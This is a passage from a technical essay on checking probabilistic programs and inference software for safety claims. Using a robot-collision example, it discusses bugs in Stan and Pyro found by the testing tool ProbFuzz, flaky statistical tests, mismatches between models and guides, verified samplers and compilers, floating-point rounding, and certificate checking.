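
A monitor may also react too late. Suppose fog covers the robot's site for a whole day, and the engineer tries to detect it by counting how often the two sensors disagree. They disagree in about 3.9% of rounds in clear air and 7.8% in fog. False alarms cause much of the disagreement in both cases. The engineer would need roughly 500 rounds to tell these rates apart reliably, and the robot would have about five collisions in that time.

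Measuring visibility directly would be much better. If fog is present in 10% of rounds, and a meter detects it 99% of the time and makes the robot wait, the collision probability falls to about 0.00025. This figure holds only if the meter's failures are unrelated to the sensors'. If the meter fails mainly in the fog that hides obstacles best, the engineer has repeated the original mistake of treating related failures as unrelated.

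### New conditions

Dalrymple and colleagues criticize testing because past data cannot show that a system will be safe in conditions the data do not cover. They give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them, and they argue that powerful AI systems will create unprecedented situations. The same criticism applies to world models, because engineers also fit and check them on past data.

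One reply is that a model of causes can predict results under new conditions, which a summary of past results cannot. Suppose the robot moves to a site with fog in half of all rounds. The program that includes fog predicts a collision probability of about 0.024, while a program with a fixed joint miss rate of 1% still predicts 0.005. The higher figure is right only if the sensors perform as well in the new site's fog as they did in the old site's. Gelman and colleagues had a similar problem with a model of golf putting that they derived from first principles. When they tested it on new data, they had to add how hard the player hits the ball, and then a further "fudge factor".

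Another reply is to make the tests resemble the move to new conditions. Gelman and colleagues recommend sometimes holding out whole groups of data, because holding out individual survey answers may not reveal an improvement in predictions for a US state. An engineer with logs from ten sites could fit the program to nine and predict the tenth. If only one site is foggy, holding out random rounds leaves some foggy rounds in the fitting data, while holding out the whole site shows how badly the program does without them. This still tests only the differences among the ten sites, and a site with snow could differ from all of them.

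## Checking the software that does the inference

Even if a program describes the robot's surroundings perfectly, the engineer gets a number from it only by running more software. GuBPI's bounds showed that Pyro had returned a wrong posterior, and GuBPI itself later turned out to have a bug. A fault in any of the following parts can change the answer:

| Part | Example of a fault | Effect on the answer |
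|---|---|---|
| Parser | Reads `a - b - c` as `a - (b - c)` | The tool analyses a different program |
| Compiler | Repeats a random draw instead of reusing its value | The robot's collision probability rises from 0.0245 to about 0.33 |
| Density functions | Leave out a Gaussian's term for the noise level | The posterior drifts towards too much noise |
| Automatic differentiation, which computes slopes | Returns a wrong slope | Variational inference settles on the wrong approximation; Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is usually just slow, because it still tests each move against the density |
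| Random numbers | 100 processors start from the same seed | 10,000 simulated shifts contain only 100 different ones, so the interval is far too narrow |
| Floating-point arithmetic | Rounds a tiny weight to zero | A rare accident appears impossible |
| Solver | Accepts a false inequality | A "proven" bound may be false |

A crash at least warns the engineer. The faults that matter most for a safety claim produce a plausible number.

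### Bugs in three systems

In *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems* (2018), Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues searched the development histories of Stan, Pyro and Edward, another Python library. Of 455 changes that fixed code, 118 concerned probabilistic inference. The researchers then built ProbFuzz, a testing tool that found 67 new bugs.

| Kind of bug | Fixed earlier | Found by ProbFuzz | Usual effect |
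|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm or accuracy | 35 | 5 | Wrong but plausible results |
| Data dimensions or boundary values | 38 | 54 | Crashes or invalid numbers |
| General numerical | 19 | 3 | Inaccurate or invalid numbers |
| Language or translation | 26 | 5 | Failed builds, crashes or wrong results |

The earlier accuracy bugs included formulas with missing terms and code that counted some variables twice.

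ProbFuzz works in four steps:

1. A developer writes a template, such as a linear regression, with gaps for the distributions and their parameters.
2. ProbFuzz fills the gaps at random. It chooses the distribution of the data first, then priors that produce only permitted values, such as a positive noise level. It deliberately sets some parameters at or near the edge of their permitted range.
3. It generates data and translates the program for each system.
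4. It runs the programs and reports crashes, invalid numbers, unusually slow runs and disagreements about the posterior mean. For small programs, it can also compare the results with an exact answer from PSI.

To compare two means x and y, ProbFuzz computes |x − y| / (|x| + |y|). The researchers inspected programs for which this exceeded 0.1. This threshold is sensible for finding bugs but loose for a safety claim. If one system gave 0.0245 for the robot's collision probability and another gave 0.0299, ProbFuzz would not flag the difference.

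Pyro had 45 of the new bugs, Edward 16 and Stan 6. Developers accepted fixes for 51 and rejected 8. The researchers counted each corrected place in the code separately, so 30 of the accepted fixes came from a single change to PyTorch, the library Pyro is built on. Most of the new bugs were missing checks on the range or shape of a value, and only five potentially affected accuracy.

An accuracy problem in Stan produced a wrong but plausible result. In the test data, y was always exactly seven times x, so the posterior mean of the slope should have been about 7. Edward, Pyro and BUGS (Stan's predecessor) all gave this answer, but Stan gave about 1. That was close to the prior mean of 1.1, so someone who didn't know the right answer could easily have believed it.

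The program gave the noise level a prior that allowed only values between 0 and 1. Stan's developers recommend also declaring such limits separately, but the program didn't. Stan therefore tried values outside the range, where the log density is undefined. Stan printed warnings, but it often reaches the right answer despite such warnings. Declaring the limits fixed the problem. It's debatable whether the bug was in Stan or in the program, but a safety claim based on the result would have been wrong either way.

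These figures describe software from 2018, and there seems to be no comparable count for current versions. *Storm*, by Dutta, Zhang and colleagues, presents a later tool that shrinks a failing program to help developers find the fault. (It is unrelated to the model checker of the same name.) *Transforming Probabilistic Programs for Model Checking* (2020) automates simulation-based calibration and predictive checks for Stan by rewriting the user's program.

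### Testing a random answer

Suppose a developer tests a simulator by running 10,000 of the robot's shifts and accepting any count from 214 to 276 collisions. A correct simulator gives 245 on average but fails this test about 4% of the time. If a bug raises the collision probability to 0.0255, which is above the robot's limit, the simulator still passes about 91% of the time. Catching this bug 95% of the time, while failing a correct simulator only 5% of the time, would take about 320,000 shifts.

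A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. A developer can stop the false alarms by accepting a wider range of results, but the test then misses more bugs. Dutta and colleagues note that tests of probabilistic systems often check only that a result lies in a loosely defined interval.

The developer also has to know the right answer, but people mostly use inference software on problems whose answers they don't know. Comparing several systems helps, but two systems built on the same library can share its faults. The boundary bugs in PyTorch, for example, could have affected any language that used its distributions. Bounds from an interval method are a more independent reference. According to *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, testing inference software on small examples is one of GuBPI's best uses.

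Another approach is to test properties that a correct result should have. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (Jarma, Dall and colleagues, 2026) turned advice from a popular statistics textbook into 17 automatic checks. One generates data from known parameter values and tests whether the posterior's intervals contain them. Another tests whether the posterior differs from the prior. The researchers paired these checks with 59 PyMC models to make 123 tests, and ran each test 200 times. Only six tests gave inconsistent results, all on complex models. This is encouraging, although a test that fails once in a thousand runs would have about an 82% chance of passing all 200.

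They also measured whether the checks catch ordinary coding errors. A standard tool made 3,797 altered versions of the models, for example by replacing a multiplication with a subtraction. Most crashed before a check could run, and those that passed had essentially the same distributions as the originals. Standard methods for judging a set of tests therefore work poorly here. Changing the numbers in a model caused the most failed checks, so a developer could use errors of that kind to judge the checks instead.

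Such tests check the model and the inference software together, so a failure doesn't show which is at fault. Errors in the model can be just as hard to notice. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) uses 200 programs with errors such as a wrong likelihood or a missing variable, and all 200 compile and run.

### Proposals that do not match the model

Software can rule out some errors before inference starts. In Pyro's variational inference, the user supplies two programs, the model and an approximation called the guide. According to Pyro's *SVI Part I*, the names of the random values in the two programs must match one to one, but the distributions may differ, so the names can match even if the two programs allow different values.

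Suppose the model restricts the robot's miss rate to between 0 and 1, and the guide uses a Gaussian with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.03. About 5% of the guide's probability is then below zero, where the model assigns zero probability, so the divergence between the two is infinite and the optimiser has no valid objective. If the optimiser draws one value per step, the problem doesn't show in about 95% of steps, because the value drawn is one the model allows.

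Importance sampling can fail in the opposite way, when its proposal leaves out values that the model allows. If the proposal generated only miss rates up to 0.05, the robot's claim would appear true whatever the log contained.

*Towards Verified Stochastic Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that checks, without running either program, whether a Pyro model and its guide can produce the same values. It also looks for arrays whose dimensions don't match. In eight examples from Pyro's website, the tool found a bug in one and a non-standard use of the inference software in another, and showed that the other six met the required assumptions. These results suggest that ordinary users also make such mistakes.

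*Trace types and denotational semantics for sound programmable inference in probabilistic languages* (Lew, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2020) builds the check into the language. A program's type describes the random values a run can contain. If the types of a model and a proposal show that the proposal covers everything the model allows, the weights can correct for the difference. Lew and colleagues use this to prove that custom programs for variational inference, importance sampling, sequential Monte Carlo and Markov chain Monte Carlo are sound. According to *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (2021), these types support `while` loops with no fixed limit but not general recursion. They can therefore handle a loop of the form in the robot's Python program, but not the recursive version in Church. The guide types in the 2021 paper allow precise analysis of complicated branching,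 but the model and guide must draw their values in the same order.

None of these checks shows that an approximation is close.

### Verified compilers and samplers

A stronger approach is to prove that the inference software is correct. *Verifying Handcoded Probabilistic Inference Procedures* (2018) expresses correctness as a logical formula. The formula requires the procedure to return the conditional probability that the model defines, for every observation and every value of the unknown. For one reading from the robot's sensor, the procedure must return a probability of 0.84 for an obstacle if the sensor reports one and 0.0056 if it doesn't.

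For a whole language, researchers have to prove that the compiler preserves each program's meaning. *Compiling Stan to Generative Probabilistic Languages and Extension to Deep Probabilistic Programming* (2018) proves this for a method of translating Stan into other probabilistic languages, and tests the method with a compiler from Stan to Pyro. Such a proof doesn't rule out mistakes in the code that implements the method. Proof assistants such as Coq and Lean can check proofs about the code itself, and researchers have used them for three systems.

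| System | What is proved | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|
| ProbCompCert, in Coq | Several compiler steps preserve the posterior that the Stan program defines | Arithmetic is exact; the sampling algorithm is correct |
| Zar, in Coq | The compiled sampler follows the distribution that the program defines, including loops and conditioning | Random bits are fair and independent; the translation from Coq into runnable code is correct |
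| SampCert, in Lean | Samplers for two kinds of random noise have exactly the right distribution | The source of randomness is uniform; the deployed code matches the Lean version |

*Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* cites ProbCompCert, which Joseph Tassarotti and Jean-Baptiste Tristan published in 2023, as a formal verification of a subset of Stan. One compiler step shows why such verification is useful. Stan converts a miss rate m between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any real value, which its sampler handles more easily. It must then multiply the density by m(1 − m) to correct for how the conversion stretches the scale. Suppose the prior is beta(1, 19) and the sensor missed 5 of 100 obstacles. The posterior mean is 6/120, or 0.05, but a compiler that omitted the correction would give 5/118, or about 0.042. Both look reasonable, and the lower one makes the robot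 appear safer than it is. While verifying ProbCompCert, Tassarotti and Tristan also found an error in Stan's reference manual.

Zar, which Alexander Bagnall and colleagues also published in 2023, builds every random choice from fair coin flips. For the robot's obstacle probability of 0.1, a sampler could flip four coins to choose a number from 0 to 15, try again if it is 10 or more, and report an obstacle if it is 0. This gives a probability of exactly 1/10 and takes 6.4 flips on average. Zar covers the robot's whole loop, but it still produces samples, so an engineer would get a confidence statement instead of a bound.

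SampCert has the narrower purpose of generating noise for differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding random errors to published statistics. Small defects in the noise can reveal private data, so an exact distribution matters more here than in most simulations. Amazon's cloud business uses the verified samplers.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most proofs about probabilistic programs use real numbers, while most inference software uses floating-point numbers. The resulting error is usually tiny, but it can be large relative to the probability of a rare event. Suppose a random number generator returns multiples of 2^−32, starting from 0, and a program tests whether the result is below 10^−12. Only 0 passes, so the event happens with probability 2^−32, more than 200 times as often as it should. If the generator never returns 0, the event never happens.

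Rounding can also make a bound false. The robot's exact collision probability is 0.005 / 0.204, or about 0.0245098. A computer that kept three significant digits would round this to 0.0245, which is too low to be an upper bound. Rounding up to 0.0246 gives a valid bound.

Interval tools such as Bryant's round the lower endpoint down and the upper endpoint up at every step, so rounding errors only make the interval wider. Every operation has to be rounded this way, including functions such as exp and log, for which many standard libraries guarantee no maximum error. A soundness theorem for intervals with real endpoints doesn't cover software that rounds those endpoints to the nearest available number.

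Exact fractions are often too slow for finding a bound but fast enough for checking one, which is how Diabolo uses them.

### Verifying the tool or checking its result

Diabolo's final check is one alternative to verifying a whole tool. The tool produces a certificate along with its answer, and a much smaller program checks the certificate, so the search can use unreliable methods such as neural networks. With a verified tool such as Zar, no result needs a separate check, but developers have to extend the proof whenever they change the verified code.

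Invariants and supermartingales suit this approach best. For the robot, the checker only has to confirm the inequality for one round. Caesar uses Z3 for this, but a few lines of code with exact fractions would be enough. Programs with many variables lead to harder inequalities that must hold in every state, so their certificates may need a longer proof.

Interval methods could also produce certificates, each listing boxes with a range of results and weights for every box. The checker would recompute the ranges and confirm that the boxes cover every run. That check would probably have caught the bug in GuBPI, which had apparently skipped some runs. For a decision diagram, the checker can easily repeat the counting, but it also has to confirm that the diagram represents the program. With unrolling, the simplest check is to repeat the whole calculation.

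Simulation allows only a partial check. Anyone can recompute a Clopper–Pearson limit from the number of failures, or repeat the runs from the same seeds, but neither shows that the random numbers were independent.

Markov chain Monte Carlo has no general equivalent, because a list of posterior draws doesn't prove that the chain has converged. Bhatnagar and colleagues' hardness result suggests that some converged chains have no short, easily checked proof of convergence. If every converged chain had one, every logical formula without a solution would have a short proof that it has none, which most computer scientists think is false.

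A checker also depends on the theorem that makes its certificates valid. Even a perfect checker would have accepted false claims if it had used the 2024 termination rule that Labbadi and colleagues found to be unsound. The checker must be given the right program, too. If someone translates the robot's code from Pyro into Caesar's language and types 0.005 for the miss rate instead of 0.05, a correct checker will confirm a bound of 0.0025 that doesn't apply to the original program.
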